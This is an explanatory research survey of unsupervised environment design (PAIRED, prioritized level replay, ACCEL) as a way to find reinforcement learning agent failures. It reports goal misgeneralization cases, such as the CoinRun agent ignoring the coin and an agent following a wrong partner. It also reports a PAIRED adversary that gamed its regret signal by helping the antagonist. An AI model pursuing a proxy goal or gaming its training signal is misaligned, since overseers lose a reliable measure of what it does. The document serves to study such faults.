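# Unsupervised environment design as an automated search for agent failures

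## Background: levels, regret and two kinds of failure

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training reinforcement learning agents. An automatic process chooses the training environments and keeps changing them according to how the current agent performs. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They proposed it because a developer who wants an agent to cope with the real world must decide which situations to train it on, and nobody can list all the awkward ones in advance.

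UED's proponents have mostly presented it as a way to get more capable agents, or to get them with less training. But because UED searches for environments in which an agent does badly, it may also help researchers find out what is wrong with the agent. They now do much of that work by hand, altering an environment, watching what a trained agent does there, and working out which feature of the environment its behaviour depends on. It is unclear how much of this an automatic search can take over, and what sort of fault it would find. An agent may do badly because it lacks a skill, or because it skilfully pursues something its designer never wanted.

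### Agents, levels and free parameters

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the designer's reward function gives it a number, the reward. The agent's policy, a neural network in the studies discussed here, determines how likely each action is for a given observation. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count slightly less, so a reward received *t* steps in is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

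The designer expresses the intended goal through the reward function. For a mouse in a maze, the reward might be 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else.

Dennis and colleagues ask the designer for an environment with some features left open, which they call free parameters. In a maze, these could be the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese it has to reach. Fixing all of them gives one level. The level space is the set of all levels that the free parameters allow, and it gets large quickly. A 13 by 13 grid, where each square is either wall or floor, has more than 10^50 possible wall layouts, not counting where the mouse and cheese go.

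An agent can train on only a small fraction of the possible levels, so some method has to select them. The standard method is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of how the agent is doing. UED instead uses an adversary (called the teacher in some papers), a process that chooses or builds levels in response to the current agent. A person still decides which parameters are free, and the adversary can propose only levels that those parameters allow.

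### The loop that researchers run by hand

In the manual procedure, a researcher trains an agent and then, in the probe step, tests it in altered environments to learn which features its behaviour depends on. If the agent relies on a feature it should not, the researcher randomizes that feature so that it no longer predicts reward, and repeats the loop.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) followed this loop with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. There is no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin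 to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, running and jumping as competently as before.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it more. Because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, they also computed how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

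The probe step in this story consists of four tasks: proposing altered levels, detecting that the agent fails in them, identifying the feature responsible, and deciding what to randomize. A program can automate one of these tasks without automating the others.

Proposing a change that would reveal the failure was easy in CoinRun because the researchers had fixed the coin's position and knew to move it. The right change can be less obvious. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a grid where apples earn a reward of 1, collisions with monsters earn a reward of -1, and shields destroy monsters on contact. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was sensible. When the researchers ran the same agent for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had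 gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake. Lengthening the episode revealed the failure, and a search whose free parameters included neither episode length nor the number of monsters would have missed it.

A low return is evidence against an agent only if the level can be completed. In CoinRun, the return was enough to detect failure, partly because the researchers had made sure that the agent could reach every relocated coin.

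Identifying the feature an agent relies on takes a hypothesis and an experiment to test it. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, which look the same in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which favours "move right". But the part of the network that estimates future return gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had come to depend on a different feature from the part that chooses actions. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In both cases the researchers had thought of the rival explanations beforehand, and they grant that others might fit the same behaviour.

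A designer who knows which feature to randomize must still decide how much to randomize it. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and enlarged the region in stages. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough in other environments.

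Predicting from an agent's training how it will behave in other environments would save much of this labour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem using agents trained to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in successive stages. Without reliable predictions, a person or an automated method has to test the agent in those environments.

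### Lacking the skill and pursuing the wrong goal

A capability failure occurs when an agent does badly because it lacks the skill the situation calls for, whatever goal it pursues. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels. In CoinRun, "reach the right-hand end" was a proxy for "reach the coin", and both goals called for the same behaviour as long as the coin was always at the right-hand end.

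The same agent can fail in both ways. In slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare the relocated coin test with one that changes the contrast of the CoinRun agent's image, which causes a capability failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map. If they replace the expert with a partner that always takes a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows that partner round the obstacles and keeps losing reward, even though it can observe its past reward.

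Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues apply the term when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize some other reward. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if it could learn to do so with little further tuning compared with learning from scratch. This matters in borderline cases, such as when an agent heads confidently for the wrong object but could not have reached the right one anyway. Their definition concerns the agent's behaviour, and they state that it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

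Langosco and colleagues also tried to make that claim measurable. They compute how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing a goal from a list of candidates, and how probable it is if the agent is a mere device, a fixed table of responses to whatever is in front of it. If the return is low and the path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation, they classify the failure as goal misgeneralization. They tested this on artificial paths in a small gridworld, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. The method gave paths leading to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and wandering paths about 0.07. The two kinds of path were clearly separated, but they had been constructed to show the difference. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible list of candidate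 goals is hard to write down.

The distinction matters in practice because an agent that blunders among the spheres usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that follows the wrong partner runs up large losses. Fixing one fault may also make the other worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans using learned models of how the world works and of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world should make it less clumsy in new situations, but if its model of reward is systematically off, the same improvement also lets it plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

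### Regret

An adversary needs a score that says which levels are worth training on. The agent's return is the obvious candidate, but a low return can mean a bad agent or an impossible level. Regret corrects for this. It is the best return that any policy could get in a level, minus the return the agent gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, *V* is expected return under the intended goal, and π′ ranges over all policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when no policy could have done better than π on that level.

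A small example shows why this is useful. It uses the setting from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), in which a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. The example has three levels. In A the cheese is in the corner, in B it is somewhere else, and in C walls seal off the cheese. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and for simplicity there is no discounting. The example compares an agent that follows the intended goal with two faulty ones. The corner-goer heads for the corner in every level, and in B its route does not cross the cheese. The poor navigator tries to reach the cheese but cannot find its way through B.

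| Level | Return, goal-following agent | Return, corner-goer | Return, poor navigator | Best possible return | Regret, goal-following agent | Regret, either faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that training draws levels from a fixed mixture, 99% A and 1% B. Each faulty agent then has an average return of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, against 1.00 for the agent that does everything right. Training is never exact, and a gap of 0.01 provides only a weak signal, so both faults could easily survive.

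Suppose instead that an adversary looks for levels with low return. Either faulty agent scores 0 on both B and C, so the adversary has no reason to prefer B, even though only B would teach the agent something. With the goal-following agent, the adversary always chooses C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such a search on generated mazes. For most of their training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the search stored were unsolvable, although only around 18% of the mazes with cheese in the corner were unsolvable before the search selected among them.

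An adversary that looks for high regret chooses B, where both faulty agents have a regret of 1, over A and C, where they have none. B can also be called a distinguishing level for the corner proxy, meaning a level in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally and still score badly on the intended one. The adversary finds B without being given any information about corners.

But the corner-goer and the poor navigator have exactly the same regret in every level, so regret can show where an agent fails without showing which kind of failure it is. Of the four jobs, regret helps with proposing levels and detecting failure, but it doesn't directly help with naming the feature responsible. Telling the two agents apart requires other evidence, such as where they end up in B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained agents a second time, on whether they reached the corner, which they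 could do because they had picked out the proxy goal before they started.

Regret is also harder to compute than return, because it requires knowing the best possible return. In a small maze, a shortest-path algorithm can compute this exactly. Elsewhere it is usually unknown, so UED methods use a computable approximation of regret, called a regret estimator. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with UED, estimates regret by using a second agent's return in place of the best possible return.

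### Three decision rules

Each of these ways of choosing levels corresponds to an older rule for making decisions when the odds are unknown. Decision theorists call such problems games against nature. The player picks an action, the world is in some state, and the payoff depends on both. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the rival rules through the axioms behind them, and Dennis and colleagues draw on his terminology. In environment design, the player's action is a policy and the state of the world is a level.

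The principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace, gives every level equal weight and picks the policy with the highest average return. Dennis and colleagues match it to domain randomization with all levels equally likely. A designer's generator may weight levels very unequally, as in the 99-to-1 mixture above, but training still aims to maximize an average with weights fixed in advance. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case return, which corresponds to an adversary that looks for low return. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

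If A, B and C are the only levels in the mouse example, weighting them equally favours the goal-following agent, with an average return of 2/3 against 1/3. Maximin ranks all the agents equally, because each one's worst return is 0, on C. Minimax regret favours the goal-following agent, whose largest regret is 0, against 1 for the others.

Equal weights give the right answer there only because B counts as much as A. Dennis and colleagues give a payoff table where equal weights give the wrong answer. A steady policy scores 75 in each of five levels. Each of five rivals scores 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, and each rival has its 0 in a different level. If 75 counts as success and 0 as failure, the steady policy never fails, but under equal weights it averages 75 and every rival averages 80. Other weights do not help, since under any weighting at least one rival averages 80 or more.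 Minimax regret chooses the steady policy because its regret is 25 in every level, while each rival has a regret of 100 in one level. In a second table, maximin chooses a policy that achieves nothing. That policy scores 0 in both of two levels, while the alternative scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin chooses the first policy because its worst score is one point higher.

A short theorem underlies these tables. Suppose every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either class. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Then minimax regret selects such a policy, because the successful policy's regret stays below the gap in every level, while any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap. The argument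 doesn't depend on why a policy fails, so it covers both the corner-goer and the poor navigator.

The drawback of minimax regret is that it does not weight levels by how common they are. A very unusual maze that the agent will never meet after training can determine which policy counts as best, if the maze is solvable and lies in the level space. Dennis and colleagues accept that UED may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the conditions of use, or can easily list the cases that matter, as in many games.

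## PAIRED: a second agent shows that a level can be solved

The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues trained two agents on the same levels and compared their returns. If one agent reaches the goal and the other does not, the level is solvable, and the gap in returns estimates regret. They called the method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison.

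### An environment with blanks

The paper describes a level as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Leaving some features open turns this into an underspecified process, which has eight parts:

*M* = ⟨*A*, *O*, Θ, *S*, *P*, *I*, *R*, γ⟩

*A* is the set of actions, *S* the set of states and *O* the set of observations. The function *I* determines what the agent observes in each state, *R* gives each state a reward, and γ is the discount factor. Θ is the set of possible values of the free parameters. The parameters affect the environment through *P*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state, the agent's action and the parameters.

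The parameters can change at every time step, so a level may be a fixed layout of walls or a sequence of pushes on a robot's joints. Θ does not enter the reward function, so an adversary can move the cheese but cannot change the reward for reaching it.

In this notation, a UED method is a function Λ that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomization returns the same distribution for every policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that, with finitely many policies and levels, such functions can represent almost any sensible way of ranking policies. The main requirement is that a ranking never places one policy above another if the first policy's best result is worse than the second's worst result. The framework therefore assumes very little, and the choice of Λ determines how policies are ranked.

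### One round of training

PAIRED approximates the Λ that corresponds to minimax regret. It repeats four steps.

1. The adversary, which is also a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, builds a level. In the maze experiments it started from an empty 13 by 13 grid. Its first action placed the agent, its second placed the goal, and each of the next 50 placed a block of wall. Placing a block on an occupied square had no effect, so the adversary could use fewer than 50.
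2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three update their policies.

Using the antagonist's best attempt brings the estimate closer to true regret. Suppose both agents reach the goal in half of their attempts, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected difference between their average returns is zero, although true regret is 1/2. If the antagonist plays four times, its best return is 1 with probability 15/16, so the expected estimate is 15/16 − 1/2 = 7/16.

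The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable level, because both agents score 0 and the difference is 0. It also gets no reward for a level that both agents solve equally well. In the mouse example from the background section, pairing a poor navigator with a capable antagonist gives a difference of 0 in level A, where the cheese is in the corner, and in level C, where it is walled off. The difference is 1 in level B, where the poor navigator gets lost.

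PAIRED gives the adversary a higher reward for easy levels than for hard ones when the protagonist fails both. In the maze experiments, reaching the goal at step *M* of an episode of at most *T* steps gave a reward of 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*. With *T* = 250, an antagonist that needs 10 steps scores 0.964, and one that needs 100 steps scores 0.64. If the protagonist scores 0 on both levels, the adversary gets a higher reward for the level with the shorter route. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED* that this creates a curriculum, because once the protagonist learns to solve the easy level, the adversary has to find a slightly harder one. Starting with easy levels could also help someone looking for faults, since a simple level that an agent fails is easier to interpret than a complicated one.

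Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward, using regret only for the adversary. The protagonists then learned to solve longer mazes, probably because regret is a noisy reward that depends on the other agent's luck, which an agent can neither observe nor control. The agents in the transfer tests below nevertheless trained on regret.

### What the theorems assume

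In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The main result is that if the three players are in such an equilibrium, and the adversary and the antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together, then the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player. That player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the classical minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

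The assumption about joint changes matters. Take two poor navigators and an adversary that always builds level A. Both agents score 1, and neither can improve on that in A. If the adversary alone switches to B, both agents fail and it still earns 0. No single player gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist still cannot solve B. Only a joint change, in which the adversary builds B and the antagonist learns to solve it, would expose the fault. (Two agents that share a proxy goal can get stuck in the same way.)

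Without the joint assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the difference between them to zero, so at equilibrium the adversary has no level available in which the antagonist does better. How much this guarantees depends on how good the antagonist is.

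The success theorem from the background section concerns minimax regret itself, whatever method is used to approximate it. It assumes that some policy solves every solvable level and that returns vary less within each class of outcome than between the two classes. If successful returns run from *S*min to *S*max and failing ones from *F*min to *F*max, then *S*max − *S*min and *F*max − *F*min must both be smaller than the gap *g* = *S*min − *F*max.

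The maze reward does not meet the condition on successes. A success gives a reward of 0.1 to almost 1 and a failure gives 0, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9, while the slowest success is only 0.1 above a failure. A policy that fails long mazes can therefore have lower maximum regret than one that solves every maze but is slow in short ones. Replacing 0.9 in the formula with any positive number below 0.5 would satisfy the condition, before discounting, and would still reward shorter routes more. The required policy that solves every maze may not exist either, because an agent that sees only a 5 by 5 window may run out of time while searching a large maze.

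Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that the proofs describe a game with a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks that act partly at random. They consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely in that setting. Their alternative replaces the level-building network with adjustable probabilities over a set of levels and adds a bonus for spreading those probabilities out. They prove that an idealized version converges, though only to a point where small changes no longer help either side. The version they tested differs from the idealized one to improve results, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

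Reaching minimax regret can stop an agent from learning. In some level spaces, no policy can push its largest regret below a certain value, for instance because the agent cannot see something it needs to see. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent reaches that bound, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further, even if the agent could still improve in others. A person using such an adversary to look for faults would keep seeing shortfalls that no training could remove.

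### The experiments of 2020

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three other ways of choosing mazes. The first, domain randomization, placed the agent, the goal and the blocks at random. The second used a minimax adversary with the same design as PAIRED's adversary, but with no antagonist and a reward that was higher the worse the protagonist did. The third used populations of minimax adversaries and agents as a rough stand-in for POET, an earlier system that generates terrain for a simulated two-legged walker.

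The researchers tracked the number of blocks, the distance to the goal and the length of the shortest route in the generated mazes, as well as the length of the routes the agents solved. PAIRED's mazes started with few blocks and short routes and became more complex, and its protagonists solved longer routes than the agents trained by the other methods. The two minimax methods did about as well as domain randomization.

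They then tested the trained agents on new mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. All the methods coped with an empty grid, and with a grid of 50 scattered blocks, although the minimax agents did clearly worse on the latter. The differences grew in mazes that a person had designed to be difficult:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
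| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED agents still failed most of the time, but the other methods had barely prepared agents for these mazes. Jaques and Dennis describe a simpler failure, in which an agent trained by domain randomization could not find the goal in a grid divided into four rooms. Randomly placed blocks seldom form long walls, so the agent had not learned to walk around long walls.

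In a second experiment, the adversary applied extra torque to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The torque was limited to a tenth of the robot's own strength at first, and to its full strength after 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax adversary made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and PAIRED's agents coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction. Jaques and Dennis also report a follow-up project in which an improved version of PAIRED built practice websites, starting with a few elements per page and adding more over time. Agents trained on these sites completed 75% of tasks on a standard web navigation test, about four times the rate of the strongest competing curriculum.

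These results are evidence about skill. The generated mazes exposed agents that could not get around walls or follow long routes, and training on such mazes helped. But the researchers measured only returns, solve rates and route lengths, and did not test which goal the agents pursued. The mazes could hardly have revealed this, because the goal was always a green square and there was no other object to go to. An agent that sought anything green would have behaved the same as one that sought the goal. In the 2020 paper, the researchers also express a broader hope that generated environments might reveal "troublesome cases" before anyone deploys a system.

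### Faults the antagonist shares, and faults it helps to create

If the antagonist solves a level, the level is solvable, but if it fails, the level may still be solvable. The regret estimate can therefore miss a real fault when both agents have it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found this problem in mazes that contain a key and a locked door, which they describe in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. In most random mazes of this type, the agent can ignore the key because an open route leads to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the only route. A protagonist that has never needed a key fails in those mazes, and so does an antagonist trained on the same levels. The adversary therefore gets no reward for building them, and neither agent learns to use the key. PAIRED agents did extremely poorly on hand-designed test mazes that required the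 key. In ordinary mazes, PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization, a much weaker result than in 2020.

Dennis and colleagues had already tried two variants of PAIRED meant to strengthen the comparison. In one, the antagonist was whichever of the two agents was currently doing better. In the other, it was the best agent in a population. Both variants still solved the difficult test mazes some of the time, but neither did as well as the original. They suggest that switching antagonists prevents the adversary and the antagonist from coordinating, which the main theorem assumes they can do.

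Coordination can also widen the gap without revealing any weakness in the protagonist. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an unpublicized failure of this kind from the PAIRED project, in which the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joint while the robot was moving. The adversary made the task noticeably harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist, so it seemed able to tell them apart. The researchers never established how, but the agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was in control.

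The estimate depends on both agents facing the same task, and an adversary that reacts to an agent's behaviour during an episode can break that condition. The published hopper experiment guarded against this: its adversary saw only the time step, and both agents received the same torques. Mazes also avoid the problem because the adversary finishes the level before either agent enters it.

### Why a learned adversary is hard to train

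Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined why PAIRED did worse in practice than its theorems suggest. The adversary makes a long series of choices before it gets any reward, and that single number does not show which choices mattered. Even a small maze has 169 squares to consider. Both agents also keep changing, so a level that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing now.

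The way the adversary builds mazes can limit what the agents learn. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled in the grid square by square. Agents trained with it solved mazes with an average route length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the method described above. The researchers attribute this to the untrained adversary building mostly impossible mazes. Impossible mazes earn no reward, so the adversary cannot exploit them, but if it builds nothing else at first, it has no signal to improve on.

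Mediratta and colleagues saw training break down in two environments. In mazes, the adversary settled too early on a narrow range of designs and often built nearly empty grids. In a car-racing game, where the adversary shaped each track by placing 12 points, it soon found tracks that the protagonist handled badly. The tracks became very simple after about 2 million training steps, but after 5 million the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that the antagonist managed easily. The adversary succeeded as a search for failures because it found a real weakness, but it kept presenting the same one, and training did not remove it.

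### Repairs

The researchers tested two main repairs. They gave the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for varied choices. They also tried behavioural cloning, which trains one agent to imitate another, either one way, with the protagonist imitating the antagonist, or two ways, with each imitating the other. They compared the results with Robust PLR and ACCEL, which store and reuse difficult levels instead of training an adversary to build them.

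The table shows average results on test levels the agents had not trained on. These were 12 mazes and 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits. The maze columns differ in how many blocks the training mazes could contain.

| Training method | Return on F1 tracks | Mazes solved, up to 25 blocks | Mazes solved, up to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
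| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Level reuse | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in every column. Cloning was less reliable. On its own, it lowered the solve rate in three of the four maze comparisons, and the best version varied by environment. On the race tracks, the best repaired PAIRED clearly beat Robust PLR, by 110 points with standard errors of about 7. In the mazes, the best repaired versions came close to the level-reuse methods but did not beat them, and the remaining differences are uncertain with five training runs per method.

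In these runs, unrepaired PAIRED solved the test maze called Maze 0% and 1% of the time, compared with 18% in 2020. The settings may explain part of the difference, because Dennis and colleagues used an entropy bonus for the adversary in their transfer tests, while the unrepaired version here had none.

Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing the learned adversary with ACCEL's method of producing levels, which makes random edits to stored ones, while keeping PAIRED's antagonist to estimate regret. This method solved 50% of the test mazes. With one-way cloning added, it solved 79% in a separate set of ten runs, the strongest maze result in the paper, compared with 75% for ACCEL. However, cloning may make some faults harder to find, because it makes the two agents more alike, and a fault they share produces no gap between their returns.

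### PAIRED and the probe step

PAIRED does the first two of the four tasks in the probe step. It proposes altered levels, and it detects failure as long as the antagonist does not fail in the same way. It does not identify the feature responsible for a failure. It outputs a stream of levels with a difference in returns for each, and someone would still have to work out what the levels have in common. Because the protagonist keeps learning, some of those levels expose weaknesses that it has since overcome.

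PAIRED partly removes the remaining task of deciding what to randomize. The adversary's levels are also the protagonist's training data, so training can correct a weakness that nobody has identified. But if someone applied PAIRED to CoinRun and left the coin's position out of the free parameters, the coin would be at the right-hand end of every level, however hard the adversary made the obstacles.

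## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: storing, replaying and editing hard levels

A program can search for hard levels without an adversary that learns to build them. It can generate levels at random, record how the agent does in each one, and keep the most useful ones for further training. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) proposed such a method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR). It needs only a generator that always produces the same level from the same number. PLR has no information about what the numbers mean, so it can choose which levels the agent replays but cannot generate a particular kind of level.

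This simple approach has held up well. Mead and colleagues wrote in 2026 that methods with a trained level builder still tend to do worse than replay-based methods. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training groups of agents, includes PLR and two of its descendants as baselines.

### Scoring a level by prediction errors

PLR scores each level by how badly the agent predicted its own return there. Besides choosing actions, the agent's network estimates the return still to come from its current state, written *V*(*s*_t). After each step, the program compares this estimate with what happened:

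δ_t = *r*_t + γ*V*(*s*_{t+1}) − *V*(*s*_t)

Here *r*_t is the reward at step *t*. The error δ_t is positive if the step went better than predicted and negative if it went worse. The level's score is the average size of the accumulated errors over an episode of *T* steps:

*S* = (1/*T*) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent got from step *t* onwards, minus the return it predicted. A level therefore scores 0.7 if the agent predicts 0.3 throughout the episode and gets a single reward of 1 at the end.

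When an agent always fails or always solves a level, it learns to predict that result, so its prediction errors shrink and the level's score falls. Levels score high when the agent's results are still changing, typically because it has begun to succeed some of the time. Unsolvable levels therefore lose priority, and no antagonist is needed to identify them. However, solvable levels that the agent always fails also lose priority, even though someone looking for faults would want to see them.

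Jiang and his co-authors expected these scores to lead the agent from easier levels to harder ones. They tested this in grid mazes of several difficulty grades and did not give the program the grades. Replay shifted towards the harder grades during training, although in the most demanding environment this began only after about 4,000 updates.

### Choosing which level to replay

At the start of each episode, PLR decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. If it replays, it picks level *i* with probability

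*P*_replay(*i*) = (1 − ρ) · *P*_S(*i*) + ρ · *P*_C(*i*)

The first part depends on the scores:

*P*_S(*i*) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The temperature β controls how strongly the choice favours the top ranks. The second part depends on staleness, meaning how long ago the agent last played the level:

*P*_C(*i*) = (*c* − *C*_i) / Σ_j (*c* − *C*_j)

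Here *c* is the number of episodes so far, and *C*_i is the episode in which the agent last played level *i*. The coefficient ρ sets the weight of staleness.

At β = 1, three levels have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6, so their shares are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. At β = 0.1, the program raises the same weights to the tenth power, so the top level's share is nearly 1. The last column adds staleness with ρ = 0.1, assuming the agent last played the levels 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago.

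| Rank | Score share, β = 1 | Score share, β = 0.1 | Staleness share | Replay probability, β = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 99.90% | 10% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 0.10% | 30% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.002% | 60% | 6.0% |

These values of β and ρ worked best in the main experiments. The top level's share of the score part stays at about 99.9% however long the list is. The agent does not get stuck on one level, because the program rescores a level each time the agent plays it. Once the errors on the top level shrink, another level replaces it.

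Level selection has to account for staleness because a level's score is based on the agent's last attempt at it. Without occasional replays, a level could keep an outdated low score indefinitely. In the experiments, selecting by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than choosing levels uniformly at random.

When the supply of levels is unlimited, the program keeps a fixed-size buffer of levels. A new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score.

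### What replay did for skill

The main test was Procgen, a collection of 16 video games, including CoinRun, with program-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played levels they had not seen. PLR raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. An existing method that randomly alters the agent's images raised it by about 30%, and combining that method with PLR raised it by 76%. In a harder version, with 500 levels and 200 million steps, PLR alone raised the return by 35%.

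In CoinRun, the average return rose from 8.6 to 8.8 in the easier version and from 4.5 to 6.8 in the harder one. The coin was at the right-hand end in the test levels too, so the larger gain shows that the agent got better at reaching the end, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin.

Choosing good levels can matter more than having many. In a maze environment with about 4 billion possible levels, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 of them did better in tests than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from the full set.

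### Robust PLR: scoring new levels without training on them

PLR began as a practical method with no theoretical guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) connected it to minimax regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They describe training as a game between an agent and two teachers, a generator that proposes new levels and a curator that selects from stored ones. PAIRED trains its generator and has no curator, while PLR generates levels at random and relies entirely on its curator for the search.

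Suppose that the curator always selects the levels with the highest regret. Under ordinary PLR, a share *p* of the agent's training comes from the curator and the remaining 1 − *p* comes from random levels. The researchers prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is above the lowest achievable value by at most

2(*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)(1 − *p*)

where *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and *p* is 0.95, the excess is at most 0.1. But at *p* = 0.5, the value they used in their experiments, the bound is 1. It then says nothing, because regret cannot exceed 1 in any case.

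They also construct an example in which random levels move the agent away from minimax regret. Two special levels each give the full return of 1, but to different policies. Many ordinary levels give a small return to policies that do badly in the special ones. A minimax regret agent chooses each of the two policies that can earn the full return half the time, so its largest regret is 0.5. When half of the training is on random levels, the small returns can lead the agent to settle on a policy whose largest regret is close to 0.75.

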